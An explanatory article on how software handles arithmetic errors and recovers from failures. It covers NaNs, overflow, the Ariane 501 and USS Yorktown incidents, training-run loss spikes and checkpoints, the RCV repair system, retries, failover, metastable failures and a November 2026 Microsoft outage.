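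There are good reasons to continue the calculation. Hauser (1996), in *Handling Floating-Point Exceptions in Numeric Programs*, lists substituting an infinity or a zero among the less demanding ways to handle overflow and underflow, compared with redoing the calculation by a slower and safer method. An infinity can also give the right answer. The combined resistance of two parallel resistors with resistances a and b is 1/(1/a + 1/b). If a is 0, then 1/a is infinite, so the sum is infinite and the result is 0. This is correct because all the current takes the path without resistance.

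### Four results for one invoice

The invoice with a total of 120 and a quantity of 0 shows how much the choice matters. The NaN row applies only when the total is also 0, which might happen if a clerk cleared both fields when the customer cancelled.

| Result of the division | What happens next | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Trap, caught by the handler | The invoice returns to the queue without end | Nobody, until the customer or an accountant misses the invoice |
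| Trap, no handler | The program stops and no invoices go out | Staff, probably within hours |
| Infinity | The customer receives an invoice at "inf" per unit | The customer |
| NaN | The customer receives an invoice at "nan" per unit | The customer |
| Zero | The customer receives an invoice for 0 units at 0.00 each, total 120 | Possibly nobody |

A crash from an unhandled error does the most immediate damage but is the easiest to notice. Returning zero causes the least disruption, but a customer who owes 120 anyway may pay without looking at the unit price.

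The firm could add a check before line 5 that the quantity times the unit price gives the total. Because of rounding, the programmer would allow a small difference:

```
if |quantity × price - total| > 0.01:
    hold the invoice for a clerk
```

If the division returned 0, the difference is 120 and the program holds the invoice. If it returned infinity, the program multiplies 0 by infinity, an invalid operation that gives NaN, so the difference is also NaN. The program then checks whether NaN is greater than 0.01. Under IEEE 754 it isn't, so the invoice goes out.

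### How a NaN spreads and silences an alarm

Nearly every calculation that takes a NaN as input returns NaN. If the firm averages the unit prices of 100,000 invoices at the end of the month, a single NaN among them makes the average NaN. The bookkeeper can see from the average that something went wrong, but not which invoice caused it, and the program may have sent that invoice weeks earlier.

Comparisons stop the spread, often in the worst way. According to IEEE (2019), the current text of the standard, two values can be less than, equal to, greater than or unordered with respect to each other, and a NaN is unordered with everything, including itself. So "x > limit", "x < limit" and "x = limit" are all false when x is NaN. Take an alarm on a boiler:

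```
average = sum of readings / number of readings
if average > 90:
    sound the alarm
```

An alarm might use the test "if average > 90" on a sensor's temperature readings. If the sensor fails and delivers no readings, the average is 0/0, which is NaN. The comparison is then false, so the alarm stays silent even though nobody knows the temperature. Writing the test as "if not (average ≤ 90)" would sound the alarm, because "average ≤ 90" is also false and "not" reverses it. The two tests are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so a colleague tidying the code could easily change the second back into the first.

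The standard's designers anticipated this mistake and recommended that languages map ">" and "<" to comparisons that signal an invalid operation when an operand is a NaN. The signal serves as a warning for programs written on the assumption that any two numbers have an order. But by default it only sets the flag, so it helps only if somebody has written code to read the flag.

A NaN can also make a result depend on the order of the data. A program that looks for the highest unit price typically stores the first price and replaces it whenever a later price is greater. If a NaN comes later in the list, the program ignores it and reports the highest of the other prices. If the NaN comes first, no later price counts as greater than it, and the program reports NaN.

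### Integer overflow and Ariane 501

A 16-bit signed integer can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If a program adds 1 to 32,767, the result is normally −32,768. If the invoicing firm stores totals in cents as 32-bit signed integers, an invoice for 21,474,836.48 becomes one for −21,474,836.48. Java defines this wrap-around as the result, C leaves it undefined for signed numbers, and Python avoids it by using more memory. Unlike a NaN, the wrapped number isn't marked as an error, so later calculations treat it as valid. A check for totals above a limit also misses it, because the number is negative.

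Overflow can also happen during a conversion. GNU's *FP Exceptions* lists both 0/0 and the conversion of a floating-point number to an integer that can't hold it as invalid operations. Integers have no bit pattern for NaN, so the conversion can't return NaN as 0/0 can.

The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after two computers shut down. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss to one data conversion in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two such units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software.

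The software converted a 64-bit floating-point number, related to horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer. 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the number was too large to fit in 16 bits, so the conversion raised an exception and the standby unit shut down. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed for the same reason. It sent a diagnostic bit pattern to the main computer, which treated part of it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight and began to break up at about 39 seconds.

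The calculation served no purpose after liftoff. It belonged to a function that aligns the unit before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let the crew restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Engineers had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets could share software.

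The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal variable unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit with that trajectory. After the accident, a simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

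The Inquiry Board blamed both the conversion and the specification, which required the processor to shut down after any exception. This requirement rested on the assumption that exceptions came from random hardware faults, which a second unit could cover. The fault was deterministic, so the second unit did not help. Neither unit could restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown was too difficult. The rocket broke up a little over two seconds after the first shutdown, too soon for anyone on the ground to diagnose the problem. The Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending "best effort data" and that software functions should run in flight only if they are needed.

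### The zero aboard the USS Yorktown

The US Navy was using the cruiser USS Yorktown to test whether networked PCs running Windows NT could reduce the number of sailors the ship needed. On 21 September 1997, off Cape Charles in Virginia, the control system showed the wrong status for a closed fuel valve. A petty officer tried to correct this and entered a zero in a data field. A database program tried to divide by the zero, the ship's network and its 27 remote terminals crashed, and the Yorktown lost control of its propulsion.

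Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) takes this explanation from a memorandum that Vice Admiral Henry Giffin wrote a month later. How the failed division crashed the network remains unclear. Giffin wrote that the database overflowed, while Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) reports that the Navy blamed a "buffer overflow", in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than that area can hold.

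Other parts of the story are in dispute. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced such ships for the Navy, made the failure widely known and contradicted the official account on several points:

| Question | Accounts |
|---|---|
| How long did the ship lie dead in the water? | About 2 hours 45 minutes (Atlantic Fleet); two power losses of about 30 minutes each (Richard Rushton, a former captain of the ship) |
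| Did it need a tow? | Yes, followed by two days of repairs (DiGiorgio); no, it reached Norfolk under its own power (Eric Sweigard, its captain in 1998) |
| What was at fault? | Windows NT (DiGiorgio); human error (Navy officials); an early version of the control system, with no part played by Windows NT (CAE, the company that designed it) |

The fleet's figure for the duration is probably the best, since the Navy had no reason to exaggerate. *Smart ship* (Rhea, 1998) attributes the shorter figure to the commanding officer, Rushton, but he commanded the ship during the test period that ended in June 1997, before the incident. Whether the ship was towed is harder to settle. Ron Redman, another Navy engineer, also said that it had been towed in several times after system failures, so DiGiorgio could have linked a real tow to the wrong failure.

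The accounts of the cause are easier to combine. The division took place in the control system's own software, whatever Windows NT did afterwards. "Human error" is an inadequate explanation, because the software should have rejected the number the sailor typed. In Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998), Rushton says that the Navy had deliberately left out the usual safeguards on data fields until the wiring was complete. CAE had installed the system in eight months, while a comparable project would normally take about three years.

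CAE says that it responded within two hours of the ship's request and supplied a workaround that let the crew reboot the whole control system. Afterwards the crew knew a quicker method, which Petty Officer Phillip Cramer describes in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998): "All we have to do is change the zero to any number". This suggests that the zero stayed in the database, so a restart alone might well have led to the same crash. Changing the zero gets the engines back, but "any number" may not be the right calibration for the valve, so somebody still has to find the correct value.

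DiGiorgio argued that a cheap calculator returns zero for a division by zero and keeps working. Most calculators actually display an error, but they do keep working, whereas the Yorktown's network did not.

### NaNs and loss spikes in neural-network training

Developers of neural networks routinely deal with undefined arithmetic. A network can contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, the software runs a batch of examples through the network, calculates a loss that measures how wrong the outputs were, and uses gradients to calculate how to change each weight. If one gradient is NaN ("not a number") and the software applies it, a weight becomes NaN. In the next step, the NaN spreads to the outputs, the loss, and then the gradients of nearly every other weight. The network is then useless, but the program keeps running at full speed.

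The usual defence is to check that all gradients are finite before changing any weight. This check is a routine part of training with 16-bit numbers. In the older 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504, and many gradients are so small that they underflow to 0. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor, which enlarges the gradients by the same factor, and then divides the gradients by it before updating the weights. If the factor is too large, some gradients overflow to infinity or NaN. PyTorch, a widely used training library, starts by default with a factor of 65,536. When it finds a gradient that isn't finite, it skips the update and halves the factor. After 2,000 consecutive steps without overflow, it doubles the factor. The library thus uses occasional overflows to find how large the factor can be, without human intervention.

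A loss spike, in which the loss suddenly rises, sometimes far above its earlier level, is harder to handle because every number remains finite and the software raises no exception. Training software can detect a spike by comparing the loss with its recent average, but a test of the form "loss > limit" would miss a NaN, so NaNs need a separate check.

Google's researchers saw about 20 loss spikes while training PaLM, a large language model from 2022. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. The spike did not recur. When they started from a different checkpoint and trained on the batches from around a spike, they saw no spike. The spikes therefore came from the combination of certain data with a certain state of the weights, which would be very difficult to foresee by inspecting either one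 alone.

More recently, teams have tried to prevent spikes instead. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in 2025 that it had trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike. Its software monitors the network's attention scores, which determine how strongly one token influences another, and shrinks the weights responsible when a score exceeds 100. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model without any rollbacks. Both are the companies' own accounts of successful runs, and companies have less reason to publish failed ones.

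### RCV: return zero and carry on

Skipping a batch does little harm because training has so many others. Ordinary programs often have a similar structure, and three MIT researchers, Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Martin Rinard, exploited it in RCV, a system that keeps a program running after a division by zero. They presented it in 2014 in *Automatic Runtime Error Repair and Containment via Recovery Shepherding*. Rinard's group had already built Jolt, the tool for escaping from infinite loops.

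RCV also repairs null-pointer errors. A pointer holds the memory address of some piece of data, and a null pointer holds 0, which means that there is no such data. A program that tries to use one normally crashes. RCV works as follows:

1. When the program starts, RCV loads a small library that will receive the signals for these errors. In the tests this slowed normal running by less than 1%.
2. When an error occurs, RCV pauses the program and attaches itself.
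3. If the error is a division by zero, RCV makes the result 0 and moves to the next instruction. It returns 0 for a read through a null pointer, discards a write, and skips a call. If the same instruction fails more than five times in a row, RCV jumps out of the loop, as Jolt would.
4. RCV marks the manufactured value and then every value that the program calculates from it.
5. While marked values remain, RCV can block the program from writing to files or sending messages to other programs. It normally lets the program draw on the screen.
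6. When the program has overwritten or discarded every marked value, RCV detaches and the program runs at full speed again.

Tracking the marked values makes a program about 80 times slower on average, but only during the recovery. RCV detached in 13 of the 18 tests, after at most 44 seconds.

The researchers took the 18 errors from a public database of security flaws. They used every error of these two kinds from January 2011 to March 2013 for which they could find a public input and reproduce the crash. Four were divisions by zero and 14 were null-pointer errors, spread over seven programs, including the Chromium browser and LibreOffice. RCV kept the program running in 17 cases. Long and colleagues then compared its behaviour with that of a version containing a developer's patch, first on the input that caused the crash and then, by reading the source code, on all possible inputs:

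| RCV compared with the patched program | On the crashing input | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 12 | 9 |
| Identical except for error messages or similar output | 5 | 2 |
| Different but acceptable | – | 3 |
| Different | 1 | 3 |
| Source code not available | – | 1 |

Returning zero was as good as the developers' repair for 11 of the 18 errors, but it matched the repair on all inputs for only two of the four divisions by zero.

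### Why such crude repairs work

All seven programs divide their input into units and process each one largely independently. Wireshark, which displays network traffic, handles one packet after another. An email program handles messages, and a browser handles web pages. An error in processing one unit usually affects only that unit.

One of the Wireshark errors involved a type of packet that contains a count of its items. Wireshark divided by this count to calculate a length, then ran a loop once for each item. A malformed packet had a count of 0, so the division crashed the program. With RCV, the length becomes 0, but it is never used because the loop runs zero times. The developers' patch skips the calculation when the count is 0, so the patched program and the program running with RCV handle every packet the same way.

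In 14 of the 18 cases, RCV's repair effectively cancelled the calculation for the faulty unit. In 12 cases, the developers' patch also skipped the unit or part of its processing. Those patches averaged only three lines, because most of the errors came from a forgotten check on an unusual input. In seven cases, the program got past the crash and reached a check that its developers had written for another problem, and that check handled the unit properly. The number 0 helps because programmers often use it to mean that something is missing or empty.

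A program can also encounter many more errors during a run. One font error required 23,050 separate repairs because the faulty instruction sat inside nested loops. The output was still correct, though a person who saw that number in a log might reasonably conclude that the program could not be saved.

### When the manufactured value is wrong

An obvious objection is that a crash at least reveals the error, while a made-up zero can pass for a real result. One example in the tests is a function in PHP, a language for writing websites, that converts a written date into the number of seconds since 1 January 1970. If the computer runs out of memory, the function crashes. With the suggested patch, it returns "false", which indicates to the calling program that the conversion failed. With RCV, it returns 0, which is also the valid result for midnight on 1 January 1970. An invoicing program that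 used this as the due date would treat the payment as more than 50 years late.

Long and colleagues count this as one of the 17 successes because the program survived and the two versions differed only in the value they printed. Their analysis of all inputs, however, classifies the results as different. RCV ran without tracking or blocking in this test because the restricted memory that triggered the error left no room for them.

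Even with both switched on, RCV marks only values that the program calculates from the zero, and misses those that the zero affects through a decision. Suppose the program compares the false date with today's date and, based on the result, adds the customer to a reminder list. The customer's name was not calculated from the zero, so it carries no mark. Once the program discards the date, RCV detaches, and the reminder can go out that evening. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee holds only without such indirect influences.

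Blocking can also stop useful output. In GIMP, an image editor, RCV blocked the error message that the part that reads images tried to send to the main program. In the invoicing program, blocking could stop the invoice with the false price, but the failed attempt to send it might raise another exception, and line 7 would then put the invoice back in the queue.

The choice of zero is itself debatable. In a function of FreeType, a library that draws fonts, the developers' patch returns the largest 32-bit signed integer after a division by zero, while RCV returns 0. These are about as far apart as two non-negative answers can be, and Long and colleagues could not determine whether the difference matters to programs that use the font. The one error that RCV did not survive led to a check written by Wireshark's developers, which ended the program. It survived when the researchers switched off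 such checks and told the system to ignore invalid requests to free memory. That kept Wireshark running, but it also removed two ways of noticing that its data was corrupt. (Newer tools ask a language model to write a handler for the particular error, which at least allows for values other than zero.)

Long and colleagues also claim that their strategy of returning a made-up value and continuing would have saved Ariane 5. This seems right for the conversion that failed, since its result served no purpose after lift-off and the alignment function had only about ten seconds left to run. RCV as they built it would not have been suitable, because it doesn't handle failed conversions and its blocking could have cut the inertial unit off from the main computer, much as the shutdown did. Whether the strategy works also depends on what the failed conversion was supposed to provide. If it had provided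 the rocket's orientation, the main computer would have received a zero as a measurement and moved the nozzles in response.

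## Automatic restarts, backups and safe states

RCV needs detailed knowledge of the errors it repairs, but most recovery software needs much less. It stops a job that seems stuck, restarts a program, restores an older copy of the program's data or moves its work to another machine, usually without diagnosing the fault. Each method relies on an assumption that is true of many faults but not all.

| Method | What it needs to know | What it assumes |
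|---|---|---|
| Timeout | How long healthy jobs take | A job past the limit will not finish |
| Watchdog timer | How often a healthy program reports in | A program that reports in is doing useful work |
| Restart with a retry limit | How many recent failures are too many | The fault will not recur after a fresh start |
| Exponential back-off | How many attempts have failed | The cause will pass if everybody waits |
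| Return to a checkpoint or last good configuration | Which saved copy is sound | The fault arose after that copy |
| Switch to a backup | Whether the main system has really stopped | The backup does not share the fault |

### Timeouts and watchdog timers

A timeout is a limit on how long a program waits for a job or a reply. A slow job can look just like an endless one, so engineers base the limit on how long healthy jobs have taken in the past. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how Amazon's engineers first choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts. If that rate is 0.1%, they set the limit at the time within which 99.9% of calls finish.

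Take a service that runs a million healthy jobs a day, plus 50 that hang. If 0.1% of the healthy jobs run for more than 60 seconds, a 60-second limit wrongly kills 1,000 of them. The other rows use equally invented but plausible figures:

| Limit | Healthy jobs killed per day | Share of killed jobs that had really hung | Total time the 50 hung jobs waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10,000 (1%) | 0.5% | 8 minutes |
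| 60 seconds | 1,000 (0.1%) | 5% | 50 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 (0.001%) | 83% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

With the 60-second limit, about 19 of every 20 killed jobs were healthy, because hung jobs are so rare. If the healthy jobs were slow because a disk happened to be busy, killing them does little harm, since a second try will usually succeed and only about one of the 1,000 will time out twice. But if they were slow because they process unusually large files, every retry will hit the limit and the service will never finish them.

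AWS also advises against a very low timeout because a small rise in response times can push all requests past it, causing clients to resend everything and making a slow service unavailable. The server may also keep working on a request after the client stops waiting. According to AWS's *REL05-BP05 Set client timeouts*, a timeout frees the client's resources, but whether it frees the server's depends on what went wrong.

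A watchdog timer supervises a whole program or machine. It runs independently, often on a separate circuit, and counts down from perhaps two seconds. A healthy program keeps restarting the countdown. If the program stops doing so, the timer reaches zero and resets the machine. The timer needs no information about the software, so it works even when the processor is stuck in a loop.

Choosing which line of code resets the timer is hard. If the programmer of the invoicing program puts the reset next to line 2, which takes an invoice off the queue, the program will keep resetting the timer while it retries five stuck invoices all night. If the reset goes after line 5, which sends the invoice, the watchdog will catch that loop, but it will also restart a working program whenever there is nothing to send. A watchdog wouldn't have helped the owner of a frozen Zune, since the player went back into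 its loop after every restart.

### Why restarts often work

A restart discards the contents of memory and returns a program to a starting point that its designers have tested. This clears many transient faults, because the conditions that caused them, such as two threads changing the same data at the same instant or memory slowly filling up over three weeks, are unlikely to recur on the next try. If such a fault affects one attempt in a hundred, independently each time, three attempts in a row will all fail only once in a million. A deterministic fault recurs whenever the program meets the same input or stored state, however many times it restarts.

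Studies differ on whether deterministic or transient software faults are more common. Jim Gray, who worked for Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, reported in 1985 that only one of 132 software faults in a sample of the company's error logs was deterministic. In 2000, Chandra and Chen examined bug reports for the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the GNOME desktop, and found that only 5% to 14% of the faults depended on transient conditions such as timing.

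The difference probably comes from the samples. Tandem's customers ran mature software, from which testers had already removed most of the reproducible faults, while people who report bugs tend to report those they can reproduce. If so, a restart is more likely to work for software that has run well for years than for a newly installed version.

A supervisor is a program that restarts other programs when they crash. It generally has no way to identify the kind of fault, so it counts failures. On most Linux machines, a supervisor called systemd starts the background programs, and by default it stops restarting a program after five starts within ten seconds. A program that crashes every three minutes never reaches that limit, so systemd could go on restarting it for years. Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines, keeps restarting a crashed program but waits longer each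 time, first 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes.

Engineers call this kind of doubling exponential back-off. It gives an overloaded service time to recover, but AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that doubling alone is not enough. If 1,000 clients lose contact at the same moment, they all retry one second later and again two seconds after that, so the service receives 1,000 simultaneous requests each time. The remedy is jitter, a random change to each wait. If the clients spread an attempt evenly over eight seconds, the service receives about 125 requests a second.

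Retries can also repeat an operation that has already succeeded. If the invoicing program sends an invoice and the confirmation gets lost, the program treats the attempt as failed and sends the invoice again. AWS therefore recommends automatic retries for idempotent operations, which have the same effect whether they run once or twice. Setting a quantity to 10 is idempotent, but sending an invoice is idempotent only if the customer's system discards a second invoice with the same number.

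### Passing the bad invoice to a person

A retry limit ends the repetition, but the bad item still has to go somewhere. A dead-letter queue is a separate queue for items that have failed too often. In the invoicing program, five new lines replace line 7:

```
 6      if an exception interrupts line 4 or 5:
 7          add 1 to the number of attempts on this invoice
 8          if that number is below 5:
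 9              put the invoice at the back of the queue
10          otherwise:
11              move the invoice to the dead-letter queue and alert a clerk
```

The invoice with quantity 0 now fails five times, leaves the main queue and appears on a clerk's screen. The program only has to count the failures, because the clerk can look up the order and find out why the quantity is 0.

A limit of five attempts assumes that temporary problems pass within five attempts. Suppose the database goes down for an hour, in which the firm issues 600 invoices. Without pauses between attempts, each invoice fails five times within seconds, and the clerk receives all 600, almost all of them sound. If the program waits 1 minute after the first failure, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the seventh attempt comes 63 minutes after the first. With a limit of seven, all the sound invoices would get through, but the clerk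 would learn of the quantity of 0 an hour later.

Somebody also has to read the dead-letter queue. Amazon's queues keep a message for at most 14 days, so if nobody checks, the retry limit prevents an endless loop but the message is lost without anyone noticing.

### Restarting into the same fault

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars in January 2004 and stopped sending useful data on 21 January. The rover stored files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. At every start, the software built a directory of those files in ordinary memory. Files had accumulated since launch until the directory needed more memory than the software could allocate. The computer reset itself, tried to build the same directory and failed again.

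The Spirit rover reset itself more than 60 times. Each restart cleared everything except the files that triggered the fault. The loop kept the rover running at night, which drained its batteries. The engineers therefore had limited time and only a few short transmissions to work from.

The engineers suspected the flash memory and sent an emergency command that made Spirit start without it and use ordinary memory instead. The resets stopped, and the engineers could then examine the files, delete those they didn't need and reformat the flash memory. Spirit returned to normal work in early February and kept operating until 2010. The designers had included the command in case the flash memory became unusable, so it worked even though they had not foreseen the oversized directory.

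On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. The new file made this part try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed the computer. Windows then restarted, loaded Falcon early in start-up, read the same file and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected.

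CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but those already in the loop usually crashed before they could download a replacement. Staff had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after typing a 48-digit key to unlock the disk. About ten days passed before 99% of the machines were back online.

Some virtual machines recovered after repeated restarts, as many as 15 according to Microsoft, presumably because one restart fetched the corrected file before the crash. The fault occurred consistently, but whether the download finished before the crash could vary from one restart to the next.

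Once the instructions were out, deleting the file took a few minutes per machine and required no insight. A program could have done the same by counting crashes during start-up and ignoring the newest file after the third crash. Microsoft has since added a related feature to Windows 11. After repeated failed starts, the computer enters a recovery mode, connects to the network and looks for a published repair, which people still have to write.

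### Checkpoints and long training runs

A program that restarts from a checkpoint loses less work than one that starts over. Some of the best measured results for automatic recovery come from AI training runs, which save checkpoints regularly and resume from the latest one when a machine fails.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,384 graphics processors. It reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training, or about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. In 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported that a three-month run on 9,600 processors spent 97% of its time on useful training.

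Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a failure. If each save takes c minutes, failures come every m minutes on average, and the software saves every t minutes, then saving takes a fraction c/t of the time. Each failure loses t/2 minutes of work on average, which wastes another fraction t/(2m) of the time. The total is smallest when t = √(2cm).

With c at 1 minute and m at 186 minutes, as in Meta's run, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and the total time lost is about 10%. On 100,000 processors with the same failure rate per processor, m would fall to 30 minutes and the time lost would rise to about 26%. Cutting the saving time to 10 seconds would bring the loss back to about 10%. These figures leave out the time a restart takes.

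Training suits automatic recovery unusually well. Most faults are in hardware that software can swap for a spare, and they are easy to notice because a failed processor usually stops the whole run. The run can also repeat 20 minutes of arithmetic without harming anyone, unlike an invoicing system, which would bill customers twice if it repeated its work.

Some failures give no clear signal. Over three months, ByteDance counted 38,236 failures with an explicit error across its training jobs, and another 5,948 without one, such as hangs and slowdowns. When its software cannot identify the faulty machine, it may remove a whole group of machines suspected of including it and continue with spares. This removes some healthy machines too, but saves the time a diagnosis would take.

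### The last good configuration

Software can also go back to an earlier configuration (the settings and data files that control a program). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. In both cases, a configuration change reached code that assumed its input would always be valid. In 2026, Cloudflare finished a programme of changes that it says would have prevented both outages.

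A new system called Snapstone releases most configuration changes gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically withdraws a change that causes trouble. For some services, the first release goes only to customers on the free plan. If a program receives a file that it can't read, as happened in November, it now keeps using the old one.

If there is no old file either, the program does what engineers chose for that product in advance, when they had time to think. It can "fail open", letting traffic through without the missing function, or "fail closed", refusing the traffic. Cloudflare's filter against automated visitors now fails open, because an outage would be worse than some unwanted visits. Failing closed would be the sensible choice for a program that checks passwords.

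Cloudflare also prepared for failures that automation can't handle. Its engineers use the company's own products to reach its systems, so an outage can lock out the people who need to fix it. The company therefore created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

### Switching to a backup

If two machines fail independently, each on 1% of days, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But two copies of the same software tend to fail together when they receive the same input, as the two inertial units of Ariane 501 did, and as Britain's flight-plan system and its backup did in 2023.

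The switching software also has to confirm that the main system has stopped. A system that doesn't respond may have crashed, or it may be slow or cut off from the network, and these can look the same from outside. If the backup takes over while the main system is still running, both may change the same records. Designers therefore often make the switching software stop the main system before the backup takes over.

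This step failed at Google on 18 January 2018. Google Compute Engine rents out virtual machines, and a process got stuck in the part of it that distributes information about machines, networks and firewall rules. New and recently moved machines could not communicate with machines in other zones, and the autoscaler, which adds machines when demand rises, also stopped working.

According to Google Cloud (2018), automatic failover could not force the stuck process to stop. After an alert that updates had stalled, engineers switched to the replacement by hand. The Register's *Google's robo-CTRL-ALT-DEL failed, hung networks and Compute Engine for 90 minutes* (2018) reports that the outage lasted 93 minutes. Perhaps the failover software could make sure the stuck process would do no harm only by stopping it, while the engineers could check in other ways.

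### Failures that outlive their trigger

Recovery mechanisms can also keep a failure going. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock such as a surge in demand pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the shock has passed. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to components that would each stabilise on their own but disturb one another when connected.

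Their main example is a retry storm. In their model, a server can answer 35 requests per time step, clients normally send 30, and a client resends any request that has gone four steps without an answer. A simplified calculation with these numbers shows how sharp the threshold can be:

1. Demand jumps to 90 requests a step. After two steps, 110 requests are waiting. At 35 a step, the last of them waits just over three steps, so no client resends anything.
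2. If demand now returns to 30, the server has 5 answers a step to spare and clears the queue in 22 steps.
3. If the surge lasts one step longer, 165 requests are waiting, and the last would wait almost five steps. Clients begin to resend, and the copies lengthen the queue.
4. Before long, clients send every request at least twice. The server receives 60 or more messages a step and can handle 35, so the queue keeps growing although real demand is back at 30.

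By then even a large cut in demand may not help. If demand fell by a third, to 20 requests a step, two copies of each request would still make 40. This fits the incident reports that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, in which only drastic measures, such as restarting the system or disabling communication, ended a live failure.

In the model, exponential back-off eliminates the failure. Giving original requests priority over retries is better still, because it doesn't make clients wait longer. AWS recommends limiting retries to prevent such backlogs, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that a limit does not remove the problem. In the calculation above, one retry per request is enough to sustain the overload.

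Metastable failures don't always look like overload. On a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers in a data centre kept rising and falling. The cause was again an interaction between components, similar to the one between the billing and timesheet rules that kept reversing each other's changes.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable, and retries helped sustain more than half of the 22 incidents. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls such failures rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. That is plausible, because outages that end on their own within minutes seldom get reported. Engineers also had to deal with a backlog of this sort in the October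 2025 AWS outage.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, became unreachable for many customers for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the outage to a dormant defect in the gateway servers that users' connections pass through to reach the service. The defect came from a software change that Microsoft began to install in July. Under heavy load, the defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks queue for the same shared resource, until a server ran out of processor time and memory.

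Three ordinary conditions coincided that day. Part of the gateway was out of service, Teams had moved its traffic there, and North American demand was at its peak. The times in this table come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026):

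| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | A routing problem causes timeouts in Teams, which automatically moves to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Gateway servers begin to fail, with nearly 14% of capacity already out of service |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that the problem is missing servers, not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to reverse the July change on part of the capacity |
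| 13 November, 16:10 | The impact on users ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

When a server failed its automated health checks, traffic management sent its users to other servers. This normally keeps the service running, but here the extra load activated the same defect on the next server. If 100 servers share a load evenly and 14 are out of service, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than usual. If half of those fail too, each of the 43 still running carries 2.3 times its usual load.

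More than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point. As capacity there ran out, traffic moved to other regions and spread the failure to them. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have prevented this, but according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, a separate issue kept them from working.

The automatic recovery methods failed for different reasons. Restarted servers went down again because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them. The usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was several months old, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains. Switching to another gateway worked for Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, but Exchange Online was too large to move, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

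Engineers therefore wrote an update that restored the earlier code. According to El Cronista, teams had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. The teams did this in groups. Weise's *Inside Microsoft’s rush to get back online after a Global Outage* describes executives and engineers debating how to turn off other services so that a "stampeding herd" of requests would not bring the recovering systems down again.

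Microsoft also increased the time Exchange Online spends retrying a message from 24 hours to 48. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, so under the old limit some messages might have expired just as the service returned. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

The outage resembles a metastable failure, because the waiting traffic kept causing servers to fail long after the first ones did. But the defect was still present, so clearing the backlog would not have fixed the problem permanently. A gradual release like Cloudflare's would probably not have caught the defect, because the July change ran for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used older machines with fewer processor cores.

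Microsoft plans smaller failure zones, separate sections of gateway capacity and a different response to failures in Teams, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). IBTimes UK also reports plans for load shedding, in which a server refuses some requests so that it can answer the rest, and a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour.

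### Safe states

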